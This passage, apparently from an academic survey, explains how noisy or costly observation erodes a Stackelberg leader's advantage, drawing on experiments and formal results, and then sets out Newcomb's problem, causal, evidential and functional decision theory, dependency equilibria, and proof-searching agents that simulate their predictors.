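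The numbers in the noisy rows rise as players gain experience, whereas the pure equilibrium predicts that they would fall towards zero. The noisy Stackelberg equilibrium predicts that an average of 19.8 out of 20 leaders will choose the Stackelberg action at 1 per cent noise, and 9.9 out of 11 in the follow-up. In the final rounds, 19 and 9 did, which Huck and Müller found statistically compatible with the prediction. The same two leaders chose C in each of the last three rounds of the follow-up, and they said afterwards that it felt less risky.

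The followers' behaviour explains most of this. Bagwell's equilibrium requires them to play C after either signal, but in all the noisy sessions they played C after *s* only 16 times. In Huck and Müller's combined counts, followers at 1 per cent noise chose S after 90 per cent of *s* signals and 22 per cent of *c* signals. In the two sessions at 10 per cent noise, they did so after 94 and 12 per cent. Putting these figures into the formula gives the leaders an influence of about two thirds at both noise levels. S earns a leader more than C when influence is above one half, and here it was worth about half a mark more per round.

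These followers were more responsive than the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium predicts. In that equilibrium, followers who see *c* choose S 49 per cent of the time at the lower noise level and 37.5 per cent at the higher one. The actual followers seem mostly to have treated the signal as the leader's move and responded to it, which is also Huck and Müller's explanation. But the whole session at 1 per cent noise produced only 18 *c* signals, so the experiment is a poor test of how people randomise after seeing one.

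The theorem is a mathematical result about what follows when the follower is certain of the leader's plan, so none of this refutes it. But the experiment counts against using it to predict people who have played the game a few times, though it fitted beginners better. In the first round at 10 per cent noise, only 7 of 20 leaders chose S, and 3 of 11 in the follow-up, compared with 15 of 20 when the signal was perfect. Students who had not yet seen how followers behave apparently doubted that an unreliable signal would influence followers.

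The treatment without noise is also an awkward benchmark because S became less common there in the last two rounds. Huck and Müller thought the students had understood the game by round two and were bored. Only three of the leaders' 23 choices of C came after a follower had punished that leader for choosing S. The noisy treatments had the envelopes and the lottery to keep people interested, so the higher final figure at 1 per cent noise doesn't mean that noise strengthens a leader's position.

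### Paying to look

The same reasoning applies when the follower can see the leader's move clearly but has to pay to look, as a firm pays for market research. If Carl is certain that Ruth will play S, he learns nothing by looking, so he won't pay anything to do it. Ruth can then play C unobserved. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, trace this result to the economist Felix Várdy, who proved in 2004 that any cost of looking, however small, removes the leader's advantage in every equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

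Várdy also found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the advantage in full when looking costs little. Suppose, with Huck and Müller's payoffs, that a look costs Carl 0.08. He copies Ruth's move when he looks and plays S when he doesn't, so her influence is the probability that he looks, which must again be one half. Looking helps him only when she has played C, and then it earns him 1.60 more, so it just covers its cost if she plays C one time in twenty (0.05 × 1.60 = 0.08). Ruth plays S 95 per cent of the time, Carl looks half the time, and she earns the full 4.80 on average.

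This escape can be unavailable in games with more options. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy (2013) studied standard models in which firms choose any quantity or price. If the follower must pay a small cost to see the leader's choice, equilibrium payoffs are identical to those in a game where the follower cannot see it at all. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that, under certain assumptions, these games have no mixed equilibria, so the leader cannot keep the follower guessing. Morgan and Várdy then relaxed the assumption of full rationality, letting players make mistakes but choose better moves more often than worse ones. The leader's advantage returns in this case because the follower has a reason to look when the leader might make a mistake.

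The leader's advantage also depends on what the follower can see. Morgan and Várdy's earlier paper, *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly* (2007), compares two kinds of rivalry for a prize. The advantage vanishes if the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader has made, but survives if he can pay to see how effective that effort was. This is probably because knowing the leader's plan lets the follower predict her effort but not how effective it will be.

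Pelosse, in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how precise a view to buy, rather than only whether to buy one. When the leader is the favourite to win, there is a mixed equilibrium in which she earns more than she would if the follower saw everything for free. Bearman (2023), in *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, extends the argument to games in which one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message about it. A receiver who expects the same message from every sender won't incur the cost of reading it. Senders can then deviate without being noticed, which makes reading worthwhile again. Bearman proves that a large class of these equilibria survives if the cost is small enough, with the receiver reading some of the time.

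When looking costs money, people behave much as they do when what they see is noisy. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in an experiment Morgan and Várdy published in 2004, leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. If players don't randomise, the theory predicts that leaders lose their advantage however little looking costs.

### Signals a follower can't explain away

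Noise removes influence only if it gives the follower another explanation for what he sees. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer discuss some papers in which a message may fail to arrive but is never wrong. Suppose Ruth's move reaches Carl 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise he hears nothing and plays S because he expects her to play S. If she plays C, she gets 3.20 when he finds out and 6.40 when he doesn't, for an average of 4.48. S gives her 4.80, so she plays S without randomising. Because the message is never wrong, Carl can't mistake a report of C for an error, even if he was certain she would play S. A message that gets through 60 per cent of the time therefore preserves her influence better than one that always arrives and is right 99 per cent of the time.

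Errors of limited size have a similar effect. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) studies two firms that can choose any quantity up to some maximum. The follower's signal always falls within a narrow band around the leader's true output. Suppose the signal is never off by more than 2 units and the follower expects an output of 50. A reading of 51 could then be an error, but a reading of 60 would mean the leader had not produced 50.

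The economist Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that even in this setting, the leader has no advantage in an equilibrium where neither player randomises. If the follower is sure the leader will produce 50, the leader can produce slightly more or less, and the follower would have dismissed nearly all the resulting signals anyway. The leader can then profit from small, unnoticed steps towards the Cournot quantity. However, Maggi's equilibria sometimes require the follower to respond to a signal with an output that would make no sense for any quantity the leader could have produced.

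Greinecker and colleagues rule out such replies by requiring the follower to respond sensibly to every signal that could occur, including those he doesn't expect. They prove that as the band narrows, any shortfall in the leader's payoff relative to perfect observation shrinks to zero in every remaining equilibrium. Maggi's argument still holds for fixed quantities, so the leader must randomise in these equilibria when the band is narrow. In Bagwell's original game this requirement has no effect, because any signal there could be an error.

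### How much doubt is enough

Carl's certainty is the least realistic part of Bagwell's argument. In *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, Kim describes a worker whose output equals his effort with probability 0.9999 and is one unit lower otherwise. If the employer expects an effort of 10 and sees an output of 9, then under the standard theory, she must stay certain that the effort was 10. Kim thinks it is more reasonable to conclude that the worker put in less effort than expected.

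Kim's alternative drops the requirement to follow Bayes' rule when the signal would have been very unlikely under the plan. This recovers the leader's advantage, and it has some support from experiments in which people departed from the rule after rare events. However, it needs a cut-off for what counts as rare. In Huck and Müller's game, the cut-off would have to be at least 1 per cent in one treatment and 10 per cent in the other, and a one-in-ten event is not very rare. The weaker rule also allows the follower to take a surprising signal seriously but doesn't require it, so C,C remains an equilibrium.

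Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer keep Bayes' rule but question the follower's certainty. They argue that a real follower almost always has some doubt about whether the leader is rational, what she wants or what she believes. Even the slightest doubt, they say, makes observing her valuable to him, and a leader whose follower wants to observe her has a chance of influencing him. The slightest doubt is enough if the view is clear and free, but if the view is noisy, the doubt must be large enough for what he sees to change what he does. In this game, Carl acts on a surprising *c* only if he already thought the probability that Ruth would play C was greater than *e*. If he must instead pay *k* for a clear view, his doubt must exceed *k*/1.60.

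Suppose that 3 leaders in every 100 play S out of habit, 3 play C out of habit, and the other 94 choose whichever action has the higher average payoff. The signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If Carl expects the 94 to play S and sees *c*, the signal has only a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, so he plays C. If he expects them to play C and sees *s*, the chance is again 25 per cent, so he plays S. He therefore copies the signal whatever he believes about the 94, which gives each of them an influence of 0.98. Their average payoff is 4.77 from S and 3.23 from C, so they all play S. This is now the only equilibrium, so Bagwell's no longer exists.

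At 10 per cent noise, the same few creatures of habit would not be enough. A follower who expected S and saw *c* would think there was a 78 per cent chance that the signal was wrong, and would carry on as planned. To be sure of changing his action, the leaders would need a clearer signal or a reputation for being harder to predict.

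## When the opponent has already predicted you

If Carl has already acted, Ruth cannot influence his move. But if he acted on a good forecast of her choice, his move will usually fit hers. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether Ruth should take that into account when she chooses.

### Newcomb's problem and the copies' dilemma

Nozick (1969) started the argument in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb had invented. Ruth has a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday Carl, who has an excellent record of predicting people in this position, predicted what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.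 Ruth knows all this. Philosophers call people who take only the opaque box one-boxers and people who take both two-boxers.

In the copies' dilemma, Ruth is a computer program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against another copy of the same program. The copies receive identical inputs in separate rooms and cannot communicate. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the philosopher David Lewis with showing in 1979 that a dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In their version, a player gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates, plus $1,000 for defecting, so the other player's cooperation corresponds to the million being in the box.

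### Three kinds of dependence

Carl's move depends causally on Ruth's if changing hers from outside the situation would change his. It depends evidentially if learning her move changes the probability of his. It depends logically if both moves follow from the same or related calculations, so that one could not have been different while the other stayed the same.

Causal and evidential dependence can point in opposite directions. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco, 2023) gives the example that learning you own a Rolex rather than a Timex is good evidence that you are rich, but buying the Rolex makes you poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly will too, though neither affects the other.

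In Newcomb's problem there is no causal dependence, because changing Ruth's choice today would not change what is in the box. There is strong evidential dependence. If Carl is right 99 per cent of the time, the box is full with probability 0.99 given that she takes it alone, and 0.01 given that she takes both boxes. There is also logical dependence if Carl predicts her choice by working through an accurate model of her reasoning, but he may use another method. In the philosopher James Joyce's version of the problem, quoted in Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, the predictor might know of a gene that determines the choice, or rely on a study of the person's childhood. Such a prediction could be very accurate without anyone having repeated Ruth's reasoning.

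The prisoner's dilemma between copies of an agent is a clearer case. Neither copy's move causes the other's, but each move is conclusive evidence of the other because the same calculation produces both.

### Where the two older theories part

Evidential decision theory holds that Ruth should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. Causal decision theory holds that she should choose the act with the best expected effects. If *V*(*a*, *b*) is her payoff when she does *a* and her opponent has done *b*, the two theories assign these values to an act:

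evidential value of *a* = Σ_b *P*(*b* | *a*) *V*(*a*, *b*)

causal value of *a* = Σ_b *P*(*b* | do(*a*)) *V*(*a*, *b*)

Suppose Carl is right with probability *p* whichever choice Ruth makes. The evidential value of taking only the opaque box is $1,000,000*p*, and the value of taking both is $1,000*p* + $1,001,000(1 − *p*). The first is larger when *p* exceeds 0.5005. At 99 per cent accuracy, the values are $990,000 and $11,000.

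To calculate the causal values, let *r* be the probability that the box is full. Ruth's choice doesn't affect *r*, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000*r* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*r* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *r* is.

In the copies' dilemma, let *q* be the chance that the two moves match. The evidential value of cooperating is 3*q*, and that of defecting is *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Exact copies always match, so for them cooperating has a value of 3 and defecting a value of 1. In the causal calculation, if the other copy cooperates with probability *r*, defecting is better by 1 + *r*.

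The Newcomb threshold is so low because $1,000 is small beside a million. Evidential reasoning favours taking one box if that box is more likely to be full for people who take it alone than for people who take both, by more than 0.1 percentage points. A predictor can have a good overall record without meeting this threshold. Fusco quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who remembers thinking when he first met the problem that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right 90 per cent of the time by always predicting that. Such a predictor would leave the box empty for everyone. A real predictor might meet the threshold. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports 73 per cent accuracy in predicting participants' decisions from their mouse movements.

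### The argument for taking both boxes

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, set out the standard causal argument, which in Ruth's case runs as follows.

1. The opaque box already holds a million dollars or nothing, and Ruth knows that she has no causal influence over which.
2. If it holds the million, she gets $1,001,000 from both boxes and $1,000,000 from one.
3. If it holds nothing, she gets $1,000 from both boxes and nothing from one.
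4. It is irrational to choose an option when another pays more in every state of the world, provided the agent knows she has no causal influence over which state obtains.
5. So Ruth should take both boxes.

The proviso in premise 4 is essential. Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who will smash a driver's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she is better off not having paid. But she should still pay, because her choice determines whether he smashes it, and a new one costs $1,000.

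Nozick considered a stricter proviso that also requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the act, which would block the argument in Newcomb's problem. He rejected it because of a case he describes in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, in Gardner's *Scientific American* column. A man doesn't know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would slightly prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that choosing to be one would show he probably has the gene, so he becomes a baseball player. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about who his father was, but it can't change that or when the son will die.

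Later causal theorists built this idea into the calculation of expected value. As Spencer and Wells explain, Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) replaced the probability of an outcome given an act with the probability that the outcome would result if the agent did the act. Lewis (1981) used "dependency hypotheses", accounts of how outcomes depend causally on what the agent does, and weighted each by how likely the agent thinks it is. Joyce separates an act's "auspiciousness", its value as news, from its "efficacy", its value as something to do. In a passage from his 1999 book, quoted in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, he grants that one-boxing is the more auspicious act and says this explains why people feel torn. He holds that efficacy should always decide which act to choose.

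Nozick also thinks it would make no difference if the far side of the opaque box were transparent and someone had been staring into it for a week. If the onlooker were a friend who wanted Ruth to be rich, he would want her to take both boxes whatever he saw, and she knows this without asking him. A one-boxer can reply that Ruth also knows that if she is about to take both boxes, the friend is probably looking at an empty box.

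### Being unable to change a prediction and ignoring it

Everyone in this debate agrees that Ruth cannot change the prediction, except a few people who allow backward causation. So the no-influence conclusion is true in Newcomb's problem if influence is defined in terms of "do". Concluding that she should therefore reason as if the prediction were independent of her choice is a separate step, which game theorists usually take without comment. Spohn and Radzvilas observe in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* that theorists who interpret a Nash equilibrium in terms of players' beliefs take causal independence to imply that each player views all the choices as evidentially independent.

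The separate claim is false as a description of what Ruth should believe. Nozick points out that a two-boxer expects to get only $1,000. If Ruth takes both boxes and borrows against the million before looking inside, both one-boxers and two-boxers would say she has made a mistake. As a rule for comparing options, the claim means that she should use the same probability of a full box for each option. Causal decision theorists defend that rule, and one-boxers mostly reject it.

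Even someone who accepts the rule has to find the right probability to hold constant. The choice of probability doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because taking two boxes beats taking one at any probability. It does matter in Chicken if Carl predicts Ruth accurately and responds as best he can. If Ruth expects to swerve, she should expect Carl to go straight, which makes swerving her best response. If she expects to go straight, she should expect him to swerve, which makes going straight her best response. Both plans pass the causal test when she forecasts Carl's move this way, but swerving earns her 2 and going straight earns her 4.

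Spencer and Wells think such cases refute premise 4. In one of theirs, Ruth can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. He put it all in B if he expected her to take A, all in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. Whatever she believes about the prediction, the causal values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and the envelope never has the highest causal value. But whichever box she chooses is probably empty. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should take the envelope, and they adapt the case into a counterexample to the dominance principle. They still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but for a different reason, which is that it maximises the value the agent will actually get.

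### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers argue that if two-boxing were the smart choice, two-boxers would be richer. In Joyce's version, a psychologist offers people $1,000. He has already put $1 million in the bank account of each person he predicted would refuse. He has tested a hundred people who accepted and a hundred who refused, and has been wrong once. The refusers (one-boxers) must have averaged at least $990,000, and the accepters (two-boxers) at most $11,000.

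William Bamberger, an economist whose letter Nozick discusses in Gardner's column, answered that this argument compares the average payoffs of two groups, but the decision is between the options open to one person. Every refuser with a million in the bank could have had $1,000 more. Joyce adds that someone can wish she were the sort of person who refuses the money, yet have no reason to refuse it now; on this view, the predictor rewards irrationality.

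Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad rule, as when a predictor pays people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they say that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice he expects, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They also say that dismissing one-boxing as irrational begs the question, since its rationality is what's in dispute. But treating the one-boxers' winnings alone as decisive would also beg the question, because two-boxers already accept that one-boxers get richer and deny that this is the test of rationality.

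A causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box if she could do it before the prediction, because that would cause the predictor to fill it. In the terms Hammond and colleagues use, she has pre-policy influence on him but no post-policy influence. Several of Gardner's readers made a similar distinction, saying they would try their best to decide on one box if the prediction came after they had started thinking about the problem, and would take both if it came before.

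### When a correlation gives no control

Evidential decision theory does well in Newcomb's problem but badly in medical cases. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless in this imaginary world. Smoking is worth $1,000 to Ruth, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the evidential value of smoking is $11,000 and that of refraining is $990,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem at 99 per cent accuracy. But refraining would deprive Ruth of a pleasure without protecting her from cancer.

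Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that if the lesion works by giving people a craving, Ruth can notice whether she has the craving before she decides. Once she knows, she learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting a cigarette, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this "tickle defence", due to Ellery Eells, leads an evidential agent to smoke, but they note that it also leads the agent to take both boxes. A one-boxer who wants to use the defence has to explain why Ruth can't likewise learn from her inclination to take one box everything she would learn from the choice itself.

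### Bets on the laws of nature

The causal side has its own difficulty, which Fusco attributes to the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga. Suppose Ruth is very confident in *D*, a deterministic theory of physics. In the first bet, raising her hand wins her a prize if *D* is true, and keeping it down wins her the prize if *D* is false. It seems clear that she should raise it.

The second bet concerns *H*, the statement that the distant past was such that, under *D*, she raises her hand now. She gets $1,000,000 if *H* is true, plus $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the laws of physics as the predictor. She has no causal influence over the distant past, so a causal decision theorist keeps her hand down.

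Elga proved that, under his assumptions, no single set of probabilities supports both answers. Write *P*_up for Ruth's probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and *P*_down for those on the supposition that she doesn't. If her hand goes up and *D* is true, *H* must be true as well. If her hand stays down and *H* is true, *D* must be false. Preferring to raise her hand in the first bet means that *P*_up(*D*) is greater than *P*_down(not *D*). Therefore

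*P*_up(*H*) ≥ *P*_up(*D*) > *P*_down(not *D*) ≥ *P*_down(*H*)

So *H* is more probable if we suppose that she raises her hand, although the causal theorist wanted it to be equally probable either way. If the two middle numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, raising her hand in the second bet is worth at least $900,000, and keeping it down is worth at most $101,000.

Fusco replies, in defence of causal decision theory, that the proof assumes Ruth starts both bets with the same probabilities. In one established form of the theory, an agent's beliefs shift as she deliberates. As Ruth becomes surer that she will keep her hand down in the second bet, she also becomes surer that *H* is false, so she doesn't evaluate the two bets with the same probabilities. A causal theorist can therefore give both answers, but must also accept that Ruth's estimate of what lies beyond her influence has to change with what she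 expects herself to do, as in Chicken.

### Choosing the output of a calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which Ruth should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In the copies' dilemma, suppose a faulty button in Ruth's room registers "defect" after the program has returned "cooperate". The other copy still cooperates. If the program itself had returned "defect", both copies would have defected. Causal decision theorists consider only the first kind of change, while functional decision theorists cooperate because they consider the second.

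In Newcomb's problem, Carl's model of Ruth works like a copy of her. When she imagines taking one box, she also imagines that his model produced that answer yesterday. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion contains no model of her, so she imagines its effects staying the same whatever she does.

| | Causal dependence | Evidential dependence | Logical dependence | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Functional theory |
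|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, if Carl models Ruth's reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Copies' dilemma | No | Yes | Yes | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | No | Yes | No | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |

Functional decision theory gives the most profitable answer in all three rows, but it depends on a kind of hypothetical that nobody has fully explained. If Ruth's procedure in fact returns "both boxes", asking what would have happened had it returned "one box" is like asking what would follow if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum. Barnett calls this the problem of counterlogicals. It seems clear that an exact copy would also have returned "one box". It is much less clear what a rough model of Ruth, or a different program that usually agrees with hers, would have returned.

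The theory also makes her choice depend on how Carl predicts. She should take one box if he reads her reasoning. If he only tests for a gene, the case resembles the lesion case, and she should apparently take both boxes, even if his record is just as good. If she has seen only his record, she can't tell which case she is in.

Barnett prefers to keep causal dependence and apply it to policies. Carl based his forecast on how Ruth is disposed to choose, so her disposition helped cause what he did. This approach avoids impossible suppositions about arithmetic, but it requires explaining what a policy is and when it comes into existence, which Barnett also discusses. If the policy existed before the prediction, it isn't obvious that Ruth can still choose it today.

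### Equilibria in which the choices are linked

Spohn (2007) brought the same issue into game theory in *Dependency Equilibria*. In a dependency equilibrium, each player evaluates a move using the probabilities of the other player's moves given that move, whereas in a Nash equilibrium those probabilities stay fixed. A joint distribution over pairs of moves is a dependency equilibrium if every move that a player makes with positive probability has the highest expected payoff under these conditional probabilities.

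With the payoffs of the copies' dilemma, one such equilibrium is the following.

| | Carl cooperates | Carl defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| Ruth defects | 2/14 | 5/14 |

If Ruth cooperates, Carl cooperates with probability 5/7, so her expected payoff is 15/7. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 2/7, and her expected payoff is still 15/7. Neither move is better because their moves match with probability 5/7, which is exactly the evidential threshold.

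Mutual cooperation with certainty is also a dependency equilibrium. Ruth never defects in it, so the probability of Carl's move given that she defects is undefined. Spohn handles this by using a sequence of distributions in which defection becomes ever rarer. If Carl nearly always defects when Ruth does, cooperating earns her about 3 and defecting about 1. Spohn also proves that a pair of moves is a dependency equilibrium whenever it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, this includes mutual swerving, which gives each driver 3, compared with 2.5 in the Nash equilibrium where both toss a coin.

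Spohn anticipated the objection that this is "causal nonsense", since Ruth's and Carl's choices would each have to depend on the other. He replies that the choices may share a common cause in the states of mind that lead each player to act. But the lesion is also a common cause, and it gives smokers no reason to stop. Spohn answers that the common cause here includes the players' own view of their situation, which ordinary decision theory leaves out of its models. Players can maintain the link between their choices and rationally cooperate, or break it and defect. The critic will ask why a player who can break the link shouldn't do so at the last moment and collect 5.

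In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, because a model that includes the causes of Ruth's action can represent her decision situation as a cause of both her choice and the prediction. He describes himself as having been "a fervent defender of the two-box solution" since 1978.

Dependency equilibria are also numerous. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), a typical game's Nash equilibria are isolated points, while its dependency equilibria lie in a high-dimensional set. The concept shows that linked players can consistently cooperate, but it doesn't determine which of the many possible links they have. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related equilibrium for learning agents.

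### What people do when they don't know

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), compared how people play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma when they know the other player's move and when they don't. According to *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2024), 3 per cent cooperated after hearing that the other player had defected, 16 per cent after hearing that the other player had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they had heard nothing. A quarter of the participants defected against either known move but cooperated against an unknown one.

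Shafir and Tversky saw this as a violation of the sure-thing principle, by which someone who would defect after learning the other player's move, whatever it was, should also defect without learning it. They suggested that people engage in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if their own cooperation could bring about the other player's while knowing that it can't. But an evidential decision theorist could behave the same way without quasi-magical thinking. If Ruth thinks a stranger is likely to reason as she does, her own choice is evidence about the stranger's unknown move. Once she knows the move, her choice no longer gives her any evidence about it, so she defects.

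Other researchers found the effect less reliably. *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) compares the original results with those from *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (Croson, 1999), from a later study by Li and Taplin, and from a new experiment with 88 students. The table converts the paper's figures into the percentage of participants who cooperated.

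| | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| Croson | 33 | 68 | 70 |
| Li and Taplin | 17 | 34 | 40 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9 | 16 | 34 |

If people average over the possibilities, the rate for an unknown move should lie between the other two. It is higher than both in all four studies, but only slightly in the middle two. Croson's participants predicted the other player's move instead of hearing it, so that row measures something slightly different. Croson also found the effect in a game that wasn't a dilemma, so a wish to bring about mutual cooperation probably isn't the whole explanation.

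Hristova and Grinberg (2010), in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tested whether the difficulty of the sums might explain the effect. With awkward payoffs such as 94 and 106, 27 per cent of choices were cooperative when the computer opponent's move was unknown, compared with 11 or 12 per cent when it was known. With round numbers such as 90 and 100, cooperation when the move was unknown fell to 20 per cent, which was not significantly different from the 16 per cent when participants knew the computer had cooperated. In a second experiment, they told participants that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session. Cooperation when the move was unknown was then 21 per cent with awkward payoffs and 14 per cent with round ones, and the effect was weak or absent. That fits the idea that some people had been acting as if they could still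 influence the opponent. But the two experiments had only 33 and 27 participants, too few to establish that the effect had gone.

Answers to Newcomb's problem are just as sensitive to presentation. Shafir and Tversky found that 65 per cent of 40 people took one box. In the first study of *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 85 per cent did, but in the second only 34 per cent did. For the second study, the researchers added that the machine collected its information beforehand, and asked comprehension questions about all four outcomes instead of just the two in which the machine is right. They also recruited from a different website, and each study excluded more than two thirds of its participants, many for failing such checks, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain.

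The researchers also asked people to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, and to say what they would rather learn they had done. A two-boxer who reasons like Joyce should hope to learn that she took one box, because then she is probably a millionaire. In the second study, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken both. They may just have wanted to be consistent, but people would also answer this way if they believed that the prediction was unrelated to their choice, which is a mistake in causal decision theory too.

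## When the stronger reasoner predicts its own predictor

In the usual Newcomb's problem, Carl knows a great deal about Ruth, and she knows little about him beyond his record. Gary Drescher proposed a version that reverses this, known as "agent simulates predictor". Ruth has enough computing power to run Carl's entire forecasting procedure and see what he predicted. Carl can't run hers, so he relies on a general understanding of how she decides and how much she can compute.

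Suppose Ruth follows a theory that takes one box in the ordinary problem. Here she runs Carl's procedure first and learns whether the opaque box is full or empty. Either way, she assigns that result probability 1 whichever option she considers, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000, and she takes both. Carl can't reproduce her simulation, but he can follow this reasoning, so he predicts that she will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. Ruth's simulation correctly shows him doing this, and she gets $1,000. With less computing power, she would have had to treat his forecast as linked to her choice, and she would have got the million.

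### Two programs that search for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev modeled the problem formally, with Ruth and Carl as programs that search for mathematical proofs. The model uses two standard systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA is about the whole numbers, but it can also prove things about programs, because programs can be encoded as numbers. If a program stops, PA can prove what it returns, using a proof that follows the run step by step. ZFC is the usual set of axioms for set theory, and nearly all of mathematics can be derived from it. It is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about the whole numbers is true. PA can't prove that either system is sound.

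Ruth looks for a proof that one of her options leads to $1,001,000, and takes that option if she finds one. Otherwise she looks for a proof that an option leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. If every search fails, she takes both boxes. Carl looks for a proof of what Ruth will do. He fills the opaque box if he proves that she will take it alone, and otherwise leaves it empty.

One of them has the stronger axioms but checks only proofs up to a large fixed length. The other has the weaker axioms but can search proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gets the same results from a version that is based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's and has no length limits. It calls the two arrangements "agent trusts predictor" and "agent simulates predictor".

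When the agent trusts the predictor, Ruth uses ZFC with a length limit and Carl uses PA without one.

1. Ruth's search is limited, so her program stops. If she takes one box, PA can therefore prove that she does.
2. ZFC proves that PA is sound. So if PA proves that she takes one box, she does.
3. Ruth can therefore prove that the opaque box is full if and only if she takes it alone.
4. She finds no proof that an option leads to $1,001,000. If she found one for taking both boxes, she would take both, and by line 3 she would get $1,000, so ZFC would contradict itself. A similar argument rules out a proof for taking one box.
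5. She then looks for $1,000,000. Line 3 gives her a proof that taking one box leads to it, so she takes one box.
6. Carl finds a proof in PA that she takes one box, and he fills it.

When the agent simulates the predictor, they swap systems. Ruth now uses PA without a length limit, and Carl uses ZFC with one.

1. Carl's search is limited, so it stops. PA can write out his run, so Ruth can prove that the box is full if it is full, and that it is empty if it is empty.
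2. If it is full, she can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. She looks for that first, so she takes both.
3. If it is empty, she can prove that taking both leads to $1,000 and that taking one leads to nothing. Unless PA contradicts itself, she finds no proof that an option leads to more, so she takes both.
4. She therefore takes both boxes in either case. This argument is short enough for Carl to find in ZFC, which proves that PA doesn't contradict itself.
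5. Carl leaves the box empty. Ruth takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The idea that Carl's forecast is settled enters the second proof in line 1, where Ruth has a theorem about the box that doesn't mention her choice. In lines 2 and 3, she uses this theorem as a premise in evaluating both options, so the box has the same contents whichever she considers. In the trusting model, she never has such a premise when she chooses. She has only line 3, which links the contents to her choice.

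Everything Ruth proves in the second model is true, but she omits why Carl left the box empty. He considered how she would respond to a full box and to an empty one, and found that she would take both boxes either way. If her program had simply taken one box without looking for proofs about him, he would have proved that instead and filled the box. Her policy affected his forecast, even though nothing she did afterward could change it.

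### Whether she should take both boxes anyway

One objection is that Ruth is right to take both boxes in the second model. PA can't prove that ZFC is sound, so she has no proof that Carl's forecasts are reliable. As far as she can prove, he might fill the box after deriving something false about her. On this view, she has no reason to give up $1,000 to satisfy a predictor she has no grounds to trust.

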